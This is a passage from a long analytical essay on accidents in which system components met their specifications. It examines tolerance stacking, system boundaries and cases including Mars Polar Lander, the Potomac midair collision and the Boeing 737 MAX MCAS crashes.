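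Measurement errors are more complicated because they can cancel out. If three instruments each contribute an error of up to 30 feet to an aircraft's displayed height, the total can reach 90 feet when all three err in the same direction. Engineers often use a *root sum of squares* instead, which gives √(30² + 30² + 30²), or about 52 feet. This is reasonable for independent errors, but the total can still exceed it. If each error is equally likely to fall anywhere between 30 feet too low and 30 feet too high, this happens about 8% of the time.

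A clearance of 60 feet would therefore cover the root sum of squares but not the worst case. With the same evenly spread errors, the total would exceed 60 feet about once in 24 measurements, even though all three instruments would pass inspection. This would happen more often if something like cold weather pushed all three errors in the same direction.

In all these examples, someone has to decide how much error the whole system can have and then divide it among the parts. It is easy to give each part the same target as the system by mistake, and each part's test results will look excellent even if the system misses that target.

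### Whether the specification is what failed

One might object that a specification failed in every one of these cases. Somebody should have noticed that 5 seconds is longer than 3, or that a chain of ten services at 99.9% each falls below 99.9%. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a specification fault. If specifications also count as components of a system, perhaps no system fails without a component failure.

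An engineer who had access to both contracts and still connected the detector to the controller made a mistake, and an investigator should point it out. But that mistake is not the same as a component failure. A component fails when it doesn't meet its specification, so a specification could fail as a component only if it had a specification of its own.

Some specifications must themselves meet a specification. A company might require its engineers to list every assumption and check it against the guarantees of neighbouring parts. Whoever approved the connection between the detector and the controller would have broken that rule, so the connection document would have failed its test. Treating documents as components makes sense here, because the company can review them before it builds anything.

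The approach is less helpful for Warsaw, because whether the specification failed depends on which rule one chooses. If the braking logic only had to work in level landings within the limits of the airline's manual, it passed, according to Leyman's figures. If it had to work in any landing a crew might attempt, it failed, but perhaps no logic could do that while also keeping the spoilers and reversers locked in flight.

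One could avoid this choice by saying that a specification fails whenever the system disappoints its users, but then every system failure would involve a component failure by definition. An investigator would learn nothing by finding a failed specification, since there would be one in every case. If the rule for writing specifications was itself incomplete, one would need a further rule to judge it by, and this chain of rules eventually ends with something that people expected but had not written down.

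The fault is also harder to locate than the objection implies. The detector would work well with a controller that waits 6 seconds, and the controller would work well with a detector that replies in 2 seconds. The fault lies in the decision to combine them, not in either specification by itself, and correcting it may require two companies to agree on who will pay for the change.

These difficulties are a good reason to keep the narrower meaning of component failure. The owner could fix a broken detector by replacing it with another of the same model, but doing the same with a detector that meets its specification would leave the system as dangerous as before. The objection does reduce the number of cases in which nothing was defective, but it leaves many in which every part would pass its own test, including many of the interactions that Leveson calls dysfunctional.

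### Open environments

A patient company could compare all its contracts and divide up all its allowances correctly, but it would still have to get K right, which is much harder in some places than in others. Van Paassen and colleagues borrow a distinction between open and closed systems from Vicente, who wrote about the analysis of work. A relatively *closed* system has limited contact with the outside world, and engineers can define and measure that contact. An *open* system has many kinds of contact with the outside world, which engineers often cannot easily define or measure.

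Van Paassen and colleagues give a lift as an example of a relatively closed system. It moves in a shaft that people keep free of other objects, and it opens its doors only at a fixed number of floors. A car in street traffic operates in a much more open system, because the street keeps changing and may contain almost anything.

Even a short list of conditions can produce a very large number of situations. If 20 yes-or-no conditions affect a landing, such as whether the runway is wet or whether one wing is low, they can combine in 1,048,576 ways. Testing one combination a minute would take about two years nonstop, and a twenty-first condition would double that. Engineers can greatly reduce the work by showing that some conditions do not affect one another. But they can do this only for conditions they have listed, and in an open environment the list may not include the condition that matters.

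Van Paassen and colleagues think designers tend to rely on stories and imagined scenarios when they predict how people will use a device. This can go wrong even when the scenario is sensible. MCAS, an automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX, could push the aircraft's nose down. Its designers and test pilots expected pilots to handle a serious malfunction with an existing checklist. But the sensor trouble that set off MCAS also set off many alarms, so the pilots were already busy trying to work out what was happening. Although a sensor had failed, so not every part worked, the case shows that K includes assumptions about people, who may behave differently when several things go wrong at once.

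One solution is to close off the environment instead of describing all of it. A lift is easy to automate largely because it runs in an enclosed shaft. Airports do this in part for aircraft by fencing off runways and measuring the wind. At Warsaw, however, the tower's wind data arrived late, and water covered the runway unevenly. A runway is more closed than a street but far more open than a lift shaft, and many assumptions that usually hold there can fail together in a storm.

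Designers can also accept an open environment when little is at stake. Van Paassen and colleagues give the example of an airliner's entertainment system, which can disappoint passengers but is unlikely to hurt them. Car designers cannot use this justification, because a car can seriously hurt people. The assumptions behind parts that learn their behaviour from examples are even harder to state.

A specification can also cover what should happen when its own assumptions are false. The gas controller could sound an alarm or shut off the gas whenever a reading arrives late. Either would be safer than discarding the reading without warning, though a controller that shut off the gas too often would annoy people until somebody disconnected it. For the A320, the equivalent might have been a switch that let the pilots release the spoilers and reversers themselves. But such a switch would also let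 a crew that wrongly believed it had landed deploy the reversers in the air, and the pilots at Warsaw believed that both main gears were on the ground when only one was.

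## Accidents in which the parts worked as specified

The braking logic at Warsaw followed its specification, but the pilots also landed too fast and with too much tailwind, so we can't tell from this accident whether sound parts are enough to cause a disaster. Researchers have offered clearer examples, but these need to be judged carefully because the two best-known writers on the subject use "system accident" to mean different things.

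### Leveson's distinction and Perrow's

Leveson (2004), in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, distinguishes component failure accidents from system accidents. In a *component failure accident*, one or more parts fail, sometimes with one failure causing the next. In a *system accident*, the parts meet their requirements, but their combined behaviour puts the process they control into a hazardous state. Leveson calls the interactions that lead to this state dysfunctional.

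One of her examples, taken from the engineer Trevor Kletz, is a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water. The programmers had been told to make the computer leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm if anything went wrong in the plant. One day, when it had just added catalyst and was beginning to increase the cooling water, the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

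The sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the term "system accident" in 1984, in work that grew out of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises his theory. Some systems have *interactive complexity*, meaning that their parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily follow. Some have *tight coupling*, meaning that a change in one part quickly affects many others. In a system with both, separate failures can combine and spread before the operators understand what is happening.

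Perrow's accidents usually start with something breaking. Dulac and colleagues point out that he concentrated on failures, whereas parts that work can also interact unsafely. Three Mile Island was a system accident in Perrow's sense, but a component failure accident by Leveson's definition, because a relief valve stuck open. Leveson credits Perrow with the term "system accident", so it is easy to miss that she has changed its meaning.

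The difference affects what engineers should do. Perrow thought that accidents were inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, and that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, which means adding spare parts and extra safety devices. They agree with him that redundancy can backfire. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. But besides adding redundancy, engineers can remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts.

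Redundancy helps little when nothing has broken. A second computer running the same program at the English plant would have held the water at the same low rate.

In a strict example of the kind Leveson describes, every part met its own specification, the whole system fell drastically short of what people expected, and the combined behaviour of the parts explains why. Four often-cited cases meet these conditions to very different degrees.

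### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, as the spacecraft was about to enter the Martian atmosphere. Leveson gives the loss as an example of a system accident.

The lander had three legs, each with a sensor to signal when the leg touched the ground. The software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as it registered a touchdown. But the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and the jolt could make a sensor give a brief false signal. The software was already reading the sensors, and it stored any touchdown signal that lasted for two readings in a row. At 40 metres it began to act on touchdown signals. A false signal stored earlier would have made it shut off the engines immediately, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres a second.

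Each part seems to have done what its specification required. Engineers had seen false touchdown signals in ground tests and knew that unfolding the legs could cause them, so a signal at 1,500 metres did not mean that a sensor was broken. Under a requirement for the whole lander, the software was not supposed to use the sensors' data until shortly before landing. But the requirements that reached the programmers did not mention the false signals, so the programmers wrote nothing to discard them. Leveson places the error in the design of the system, including how its engineers assigned functions to individual parts.

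A test of the complete lander could have exposed the problem. Engineers did run one in which the legs unfolded, but they had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly, so the false signals did not show up. After correcting the wiring, they repeated the landing part of the test without unfolding the legs.

NASA expected a soft landing and received no signal from the surface, a drastic shortfall by any standard. The cause is much less certain. Mars Polar Lander was not designed to send data during its descent, so the review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had to work from documents and ground tests. The board called the early engine shutdown the most probable cause, but it could not rule out others, such as a landing on ground too steep or rough for the legs. If the board was right, the loss is a strict example of system failure without component failure. If the lander instead tipped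 over on a slope, the software fault existed but did not contribute to the loss.

### Asiana flight 214

Investigators knew far more about Asiana Airlines flight 214, because both flight recorders and all the pilots survived. On 6 July 2013 the Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people aboard died.

The autothrottle moves the thrust levers to keep the aircraft at a speed the pilots have selected, but only in some modes. In HOLD mode it does not move the levers, so that a pilot can set the thrust by hand without working against it. The 777 also had a feature that could activate an inactive autothrottle if the aircraft became too slow, but it did not operate in HOLD.

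The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying it selected an autopilot mode that he hoped would bring it down faster. The aircraft was below the autopilot's target altitude, which was still 3,000 feet, so it began to climb. He switched the autopilot off and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which in that mode put the autothrottle into HOLD. Nobody was now controlling the speed, and it fell to about 103 knots, against a target of 137, before the crew's late attempt to climb away.

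The NTSB found no sign that any system on the aircraft had failed before the impact. The autothrottle worked as Boeing had designed it, but the pilot had expected it to stop the aircraft from becoming dangerously slow. The NTSB listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, and said that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described them inadequately.

So far, this resembles the cockpit door on the Alaska Airlines flight, in that the device worked but the crew did not know how it would behave. But the pilots had an airspeed display in front of them, and their airline's procedures required them to abandon the landing if the approach was not stable by 500 feet. They continued below that height although the thrust was at idle and the speed was still falling. The NTSB's statement of probable cause is mostly about the crew's poor handling and monitoring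 of the approach.

Whether flight 214 is a strict example therefore depends on whether the pilots count as parts. It easily qualifies if only the machines count, but if the crew's procedures are also specifications, two or three important parts did not meet them. That seems a harsh way to describe people whom nobody had properly taught about HOLD. Leaving the pilots out, however, makes the test too easy to pass, because almost any accident in which a pilot mishandles a sound aircraft would qualify.

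### Hospital monitors

Chiou's own example, a hospital ward with too many alarms, is not based on a single accident. Each monitor must sound an alarm when a patient's heartbeat, breathing or blood oxygen goes outside set limits. Staff expect the monitors as a group to direct them to the patients who need help.

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Reviewers examined 12,671 alarms that signalled serious disturbances of the heart's rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false.

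It's hard to say how many of those monitors were working as specified, because the study did not test each one against its specification. A false alarm does not prove that a monitor is defective, since its specification may allow some. Drew and colleagues blamed several things, including weaknesses in the monitors' algorithms, patients whose conditions caused false alarms, and alarm settings that staff had not adjusted to the patient. A badly chosen setting is a mistake in how the hospital uses the device.

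It also did not measure whether the noise made nurses slower. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. They filmed nurses at work for 210 hours and timed their responses. Nurses who had heard more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours took longer to respond to the next one. This was an observational study, so busier shifts or sicker patients could explain some of the delay, but the result is consistent with alarm fatigue. The problem has persisted. Chiou cites a 2023 nursing review titled *Ten years later, alarm fatigue is still a safety concern*.

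Alarm fatigue is probably a good example of a dysfunctional interaction, but it is weaker evidence than Mars Polar Lander that parts working as specified cause accidents. To show this in a particular case, someone would need to find a patient whom staff reached too late, show that the staff had stopped responding because of the other alarms, and check whether the devices that produced those alarms had worked as specified.

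Air traffic controllers have a similar problem. Their radar displays give a conflict alert when two aircraft may come too close. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) cites an analysis of 607 such alerts at 22 American control facilities. At facilities that handle traffic near airports, controllers did not respond to 44% of alerts, often because the situation had already resolved itself. An estimated 81% to 87% of all alerts were a nuisance. In the half hour before the Potomac collision, the worst American air accident in more than two decades, the alert could be heard in the background of 18 of the controllers' radio transmissions at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport.

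### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operated for American Airlines collided at night over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The collision happened at 278 feet above sea level, but the published route the helicopter was on had a maximum altitude of 200 feet.

The crew probably thought they were below that maximum. Like most aircraft, the Black Hawk had *barometric altimeters*, which calculate height from air pressure. The Army's maintenance rules allowed these some error. In a ground test simulating 500 feet, for example, the altimeter could show anything from 470 to 530. The helicopter's system had passed its annual inspection in May 2024. It failed a check that September but passed after mechanics tightened some attachments.

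A second error appears only in flight. The rotor pushes air down past the openings where the helicopter senses pressure, which makes the altimeters read low. This helicopter carried external fuel tanks on small wings, which made the error larger at normal flying speeds. The mechanics' checks and the pilots' check before take-off could not reveal this error, because the rotor was not turning.

After the accident, three other Black Hawks from the same battalion flew with cameras pointed at their instruments. All three altimeters read low. The Army estimated how much each source of error could have contributed at 100 knots. The totals in the table are simple sums of the Army's estimates.

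| Source of a low reading | With tank wings | Without tank wings |
|---|---|---|
| The altimeter itself | 20–45 feet | 20–45 feet |
| Airflow around the helicopter | 50 feet | 7 feet |
| Warm air on the day of the test | 36 feet | 36 feet |
| Total | 106–131 feet | 63–88 feet |

The temperature figure comes from a test on a warm day and would not apply on a January night. Without it, the total for a helicopter with tank wings is 70 to 95 feet, still close to the difference of about 100 feet that investigators found in the accident helicopter's recorded data. If the altimeter read 100 feet low at the moment of the collision, it showed about 178 feet.

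The NTSB concluded that this was likely, and that the allowable errors in the system explained it. Investigators could not measure the error of the accident helicopter's altimeters directly, but they found no unusual wear when they took them apart. *Fatal Discrepancy* (Brotak, 2026) calls the altimeter "faulty", which is a natural word for an instrument that is wrong by 100 feet. But the word suggests that a different altimeter of the same model would have been more accurate, when, judging by the other helicopters, it would have been about as wrong.

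An altimeter error of 100 feet, which rarely matters to an aircraft at 5,000 feet, was larger than the entire gap on this route. A helicopter at exactly 200 feet over the river's eastern bank would have passed about 75 feet below an aircraft on a normal descent to runway 33, and less if it strayed further from the bank. Army and civilian standards also allow pilots to stray up to 100 feet from their intended altitude. A pilot aiming for 200 feet could therefore meet the standard with the altimeter showing 300 feet while the helicopter was actually at 400. Of 523 helicopter flights on this part of the route over 13 months, 260 exceeded the maximum altitude at some point.

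At the investigation's public hearing, NTSB member J. Todd Inman asked how large the tolerance was for equipment described as "within the tolerances for safety", and said, "I think it should be zero" (Michigan Public, 2025). His view is understandable after 67 deaths, but the NTSB's final report accepts that no barometric altimeter can be perfectly accurate in all conditions. The report criticises the FAA and the Army for not noticing that the route's ceiling was too low to allow for normal altimeter errors. Moving the route would have been much easier than building a perfect altimeter, and the FAA removed that stretch of it within two months of the accident.

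The helicopter also had *radar altimeters*, which measure the distance to the surface directly and were accurate over the river. The crew could have compared the two. But an Army pilot, Chief Warrant Officer Kylene Lewis, told the hearing that a difference of about 80 feet would not alarm her. The manufacturer's flight tests had revealed the extra error from the tank wings, but the Army had not put it in the helicopter's manual.

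The jet's collision-avoidance system also worked as designed. It warned the pilots of nearby traffic 19 seconds before the impact but did not tell them to climb or descend, because its designers had blocked such instructions at low altitude. The airline trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic warning alone. In the NTSB's simulations, a newer system that could give instructions at lower altitudes reduced the risk of collision by more than 90%.

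Most of the Army pilots whom investigators interviewed assumed that staying at or below the route's published altitudes would keep them clear of airliners, but the FAA said it had not designed the routes for that purpose. The FAA's chart called the altitudes "maximum" in some places and "recommended" in others. Controllers had to keep such aircraft 500 feet apart vertically or a mile and a half apart horizontally unless a pilot accepted responsibility for seeing and avoiding the other aircraft, which pilots at this airport routinely did.

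The altimeters are therefore probably a strict example of tolerances that were acceptable one by one and dangerous together, but the collision as a whole is not. The helicopter's instructor pilot told the controller that he had the jet in sight when he had not positively identified it. The controller, who was handling helicopters and aeroplanes together, gave incomplete information about the traffic and did not issue a safety alert. The FAA could not show that it had carried out the annual route reviews that its own rules required. Better altimeters might not have made the flight safe. If the helicopter had been at 178 feet, it would have passed about 100 feet below the point of the collision, missing the jet but coming alarmingly close.

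The case also complicates a 2011 argument by Dulac and colleagues that American air traffic control was safe because its designers had deliberately kept it loosely coupled, with ample space between aircraft and separate airspace for different kinds of flight. A system that is loosely coupled in most places can still be tightly coupled where a helicopter route passes under a runway approach. Over the Potomac, much of the separation had disappeared. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on this route and a neighbouring one came within 500 feet of aeroplanes 348 times.

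### How common such accidents are

Leveson has long argued that accidents without component failures are becoming more common. In the trade magazine Control, she attributes the increase in accidents that happen "even though nothing failed" to growing complexity, tighter coupling and software. Her 2004 paper similarly argues that engineers could once test a simple system until they had found all the harmful interactions, but cannot do that with a large system that contains software. This explanation is plausible, but it does not measure whether such accidents have become more common.

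Feary and Roth's *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (2014) reports that Boeing counted 75 fatal accidents to commercial jets worldwide between 2003 and 2012. In most of them, no major component had failed and the aircraft's systems were working as designed. The paper is often cited for the claim that such accidents make up a growing share of the total.

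This supports the claim that such accidents are common, but not that their share is rising. "The majority" of 75 means at least 38, but Feary and Roth do not give the number. They also treat the ten years as a single period, so to show a trend they would need to compare it with an earlier one, using the same definition of a major component failure for both.

Even a well-documented rise in the share of accidents without a component failure would not show that they had become more frequent. Suppose that in one decade component failures cause 60 accidents and other things cause 40. In the next decade, better engineering reduces component failure accidents to 20, while the others fall to 30. The share without a component failure has risen from 40% to 60%, although there are fewer of them. Feary and Roth seem to have something like this in mind, since they write of a *relative* increase as systems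 become safer overall. Such a rise would reflect better components, and would be little evidence of whether interactions had become more dangerous.

The larger problem is that an accident without a major component failure need not result from a dysfunctional interaction. Boeing's majority would include accidents in which a crew flies a sound aircraft into a mountain in fog or a pilot lands halfway along a short runway. Some of these accidents may involve confusing automation or badly matched procedures, but one would have to read each investigation to find out.

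Feary and Roth's own examples show how hard it is to separate the categories. In 2002, two aircraft collided near Lake Constance after an air traffic controller and a collision-avoidance system gave one of the crews opposite instructions. This is a reasonable example of an interaction between working devices and people. But their account of Turkish Airlines flight 1951, which crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, begins with a failed radar altimeter, and at the Fukushima nuclear plant an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power. Both are closer to Perrow's kind of accident than to Leveson's.

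A proper count would also need a rule for faults that did not contribute to the accident. The Black Hawk's transponder, the device that identifies it to radar, had a broken solder joint and was transmitting the wrong address. The NTSB found that this played no part in the Potomac collision. The collision would count as a component failure only if the rule included such faults.

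## Where the automation ends and the rest of the system begins

A broken part counts as a component failure of a system only if it belongs to that system. The *system boundary* separates the parts, people and organisations that belong to the system from those that don't, and people seldom say where they have drawn it. Two people who draw it differently can agree on every fact of an accident and still disagree about whether the automation failed.

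Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea off West Java on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. On both flights MCAS, the automatic system that could push the aircraft's nose down, did so repeatedly because a sensor gave a false reading. Not every part worked in these accidents, but people can disagree about whether the sensor was part of the automation.

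### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they would probably change how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) partly so that pilots of the older model could move to the MAX without simulator training. The fullest account of how MCAS behaved on the Lion Air flight is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

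The most important input was the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on each flight. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were up and the angle exceeded a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed. It then tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, which took about nine seconds.

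When the angle of attack fell again, MCAS moved the stabiliser back. The pilots could also interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, which move the same stabiliser. But using the switches reset MCAS, and if the angle still appeared too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. On flight 610, the left sensor, which MCAS was using, read about 21 degrees higher than the right one from the take-off run onwards, so the angle kept appearing too high whatever the aircraft was doing.

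KNKT's record lists 26 activations in the last six and a half minutes of the flight. The captain countered the first 21 by trimming the nose up, usually for several seconds. He then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. The table shows the next four activations, with trim on the cockpit scale, where 0 means fully nose-down. KNKT found that the captain had kept control by holding the trim above 5.

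| Seconds before the recording ended | MCAS pushed the nose down for | Trim fell to | First officer trimmed the nose up for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 seconds | 3.4 | 1 second |
| 39 | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 5 seconds in two presses |
| 27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 2 seconds |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 2 seconds |

MCAS activated again in the final second. The first officer had been pulling back on the control column with up to 103 pounds of force, well above the 75 pounds that the regulations let designers require of a pilot for a short time.

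In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of *literal-minded* machines. Such a machine acts correctly for the situation represented inside it, but cannot tell whether it is in that situation. MCAS fits this description well, because it had no means of comparing its sensor signal with how the aircraft was flying. Van Paassen and colleagues imagine a person watching the same signal on the two flights. The signal indicated a stall from the start, yet the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally, so the person would have concluded that the sensor was wrong.

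### One accident at five boundaries

The table asks whether the system failed on flight 610, starting with the software alone and adding something in each row.

| What counts as the system | Did it fail? | A natural name for the event |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS software | No | A correct response to false data |
| Software and sensors | Yes | A sensor failure |
| Those, with cockpit displays and controls | Yes | A failure to warn the crew |
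| Those, with the crew and their training | Yes | A loss of control |
| All of these, with Boeing and the FAA | Yes | A certification failure |

**The software.** Nothing in KNKT's account suggests that the software deviated from its design, but it is less clear which version of the design to judge it by. The original design let MCAS move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees per activation. Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests showed that MCAS needed more movement at low speeds, but did not update all the safety documents. The stabiliser can move 4.2 degrees nose-down from neutral, so reaching the end of that range would take seven uncorrected activations at the old limit but only two at the new one. The software conformed to the later design, which was much more dangerous than the one in the original safety analysis.

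Engineers had fitted the left sensor in Bali the day before the accident. KNKT concluded that a repair company, Xtra Aerospace, had most likely miscalibrated it, perhaps because someone had left a switch on the test equipment in the wrong position. A sensor that is wrong by 21 degrees has failed by any ordinary standard. On the Ethiopian flight, the NTSB found that the sensor's vane had broken off after hitting something, most likely a bird.

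Including the sensors inside the boundary also exposes a weakness in how Boeing had connected them. The other sensor on flight 610 gave plausible readings throughout, but MCAS did not use it. Someone examining only the software might never ask about the second sensor.

If the automation includes the displays and controls, it also includes another component failure. Boeing required every MAX to show a message when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the display software it received showed the message only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20% of airlines had bought the indicator, and Lion Air was not among them. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020.

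KNKT thought the missing message made the problem harder for pilots and engineers to diagnose, though its absence did not cause MCAS to activate. The message might have helped the engineers most, because MCAS had also activated on the aircraft's previous flight, and a report of the message after that flight could have led them to the new sensor.

Other displays worked and made matters worse. The same sensor reading was one of the inputs used to correct the captain's airspeed and altitude, so these now differed from the first officer's. It also set off the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The first officer tried to work through a checklist for unreliable airspeed, but under that checklist pilots were to distrust a reading only if it was wrong by more than 20 knots, and the two displays differed by about 15.

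Pulling back on the column would normally have stopped any automatic nose-down trim. MCAS had to lower the nose while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing had disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active, and that change also worked as designed.

**The crew and their training.** On the previous flight, another crew had faced the same false reading in the same aircraft. After 12 activations and 3 minutes and 40 seconds, they cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, trimmed by hand and landed safely in Jakarta. The software, sensors and displays were the same on both flights, so the system boundary has to include people to explain why one flight landed and the other crashed.

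The crew of flight 610 had less help and information than the earlier crew, so it would be unfair to say simply that they performed worse. An engineer had told the earlier captain about the sensor replacement, and he had another pilot in the cockpit to help. His crew left the stick shaker and the use of the cutout switches out of the aircraft's log. Neither crew's manuals mentioned MCAS. But KNKT also found that the captain and first officer of flight 610 had communicated poorly, and that the first officer's training records showed repeated difficulty in handling aircraft.

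Investigators disagreed about this boundary after the second accident. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gave a probable cause that concerned only MCAS and the false data that had triggered it. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, then published separate comments, which Flightradar24 called highly unusual. The NTSB noted that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every MAX operator four months before the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that some of those involved thought the pilots' performance had mattered even more than the mistakes in design and certification. Investigators cannot reach that conclusion, or properly reject it, without examining the crew's performance.

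**The manufacturer and the regulator.** Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the category below "hazardous". A major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a hazardous one up to once in 10 million. KNKT estimated that angle-of-attack sensors on the MAX failed about once in a million hours. By that estimate, a single sensor was reliable enough for the "major" rating but failed ten times too often for "hazardous".

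That estimate is uncertain because it rests on one failure in a young fleet. Boeing's longer record for the 737 showed 25 stick-shaker activations around take-off in more than 240 million flight hours, most of them due to angle-of-attack failures. That is about one in 10 million hours, close to the stricter limit, although the count excludes sensors that failed later in a flight. The more serious problem was how Boeing had reached the rating. Its simulator tests covered a stabilizer movement of 0.6 degrees but not 2.5, and did not include repeated MCAS activations. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but thought them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would trim each one out.

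Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would react within three seconds. The captain of flight 610 did pull back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, but he did not use the trim switches until about ten seconds after it. The FAA had also accepted Boeing's proposal to leave MCAS out of the manuals. KNKT concluded that Boeing had not submitted all the required documents and that the FAA had not supervised it closely enough. It would be strange to call all this an automation failure, because much of it consists of decisions people made before the aircraft entered service.

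### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

The answers are similar for an earlier accident, with one useful difference. On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed just short of a runway at Amsterdam, killing nine of the 135 people aboard. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the left radio altimeter had shown −8 feet during the approach. The autothrottle therefore reduced the thrust to idle, as it should just before touchdown, but the aircraft was still at about 2,000 feet. According to the timeline in AeroSafety World (2010), the stick shaker activated about a minute and a half later, at 460 feet.

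The autothrottle followed its logic, so it failed only if its altimeter counts as part of it. Unlike in the MAX case, widening the boundary to include the autopilot adds a working part that made a faulty one more dangerous. The autopilot kept the aircraft on its descent path by raising the nose, which used up speed that the idling engines could not restore. If it had let the aircraft sink instead, the pilots might have noticed sooner that something was wrong.

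Where we draw the boundary also affects how we see the pilots' role. In his *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* for the Dutch Safety Board, Dekker (2009) treated the accident as an *automation surprise*, in which automation does something its operators do not expect. The Flight Safety Foundation, summarising the Board's findings, also stressed that the crew had neglected or dismissed signs that they should abandon the landing. Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents, complained that the investigators had treated the crew almost as bystanders.

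Albright also writes that Boeing already knew a faulty radio altimeter could make the autothrottle cut the thrust in flight, but reasoned that the cockpit had enough warnings to alert the crew. The same thing had happened to this aircraft on two earlier flights, without an accident. Boeing reasoned similarly about MCAS while developing the MAX. In both cases it counted on the pilots to back up a single sensor, so a system boundary that excludes the pilots is hard to defend in a safety assessment.

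### Where to draw the line

If "MCAS" means only the control software, it is true that MCAS did not fail. But airlines always flew that software with a sensor. Programmers can infer from the claim that they need not look for a coding error, but passengers learn almost nothing from it. It can also mislead people about reliability if they hear "the automation worked" and assume that this includes everything the automation depended on.

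Van Paassen and colleagues concede that sensors may not technically be part of the automation. They argue that this matters little to operators, who care about what the automation does for them and will see any loss of support or erroneous behaviour as an automation failure. This is a sensible description of how the MAX looked from the cockpit, but as a definition it risks including too much. It would count the autothrottle on Asiana flight 214 as having failed, although the pilot had only misunderstood it. A pilot's misunderstanding may reveal bad design or training, but it doesn't show that the device failed.

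Automation is only one part of a system, and the two have different purposes. An airliner's purpose is to carry people safely, while MCAS existed to adjust how the aircraft handled. If we draw a wide boundary around the system and a narrower one around the automation, the crew, the airline and the FAA can all be part of the system that failed, and we don't have to call a missing page in a manual an automation failure.

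Chiou similarly asks whether the system includes people and organisational processes. The phrase "automation failure" explains less as the system includes more of them. She also asks whether to attribute some failures to automation at all, when an organisation could have tested for the situation or taken more account of what operators expect. The MAX supports her doubt, since Boeing could have simulated repeated activations at the full 2.5 degrees before the aircraft carried passengers.

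Narrow boundaries are still necessary because they make parts testable. After the Lion Air accident, the NTSB and Boeing deliberately misaligned a sensor by 33 degrees, fitted it to an aircraft and ran the installation test that the engineer in Bali should have performed. The sensor failed the test, which was strong evidence that a properly performed test would have caught the faulty sensor before the accident. This test was possible only because the sensor had its own specification.

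Narrow boundaries also make suppliers answerable. A repair company can promise that a sensor will be accurate to within a fraction of a degree, but not that an aircraft won't crash. If investigators had blamed only "the system", Xtra Aerospace would have had little reason to write instructions for its test equipment. A narrow boundary also separates the miscalibrated sensor on the Lion Air flight from the broken one on the Ethiopian flight, and the two faults need different remedies. A wider boundary is needed to see that both flights were vulnerable to any fault in one sensor.

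Sometimes the best part to change is one that did not fail. Van Paassen and colleagues describe Boeing's revised MCAS, which does not activate if the two sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and activates only once each time the angle becomes too high. The first condition alone would have prevented the activations on flight 610, where the sensors differed by 21 degrees. Boeing thus removed the danger largely by changing the software, the only item in the table that had not failed.

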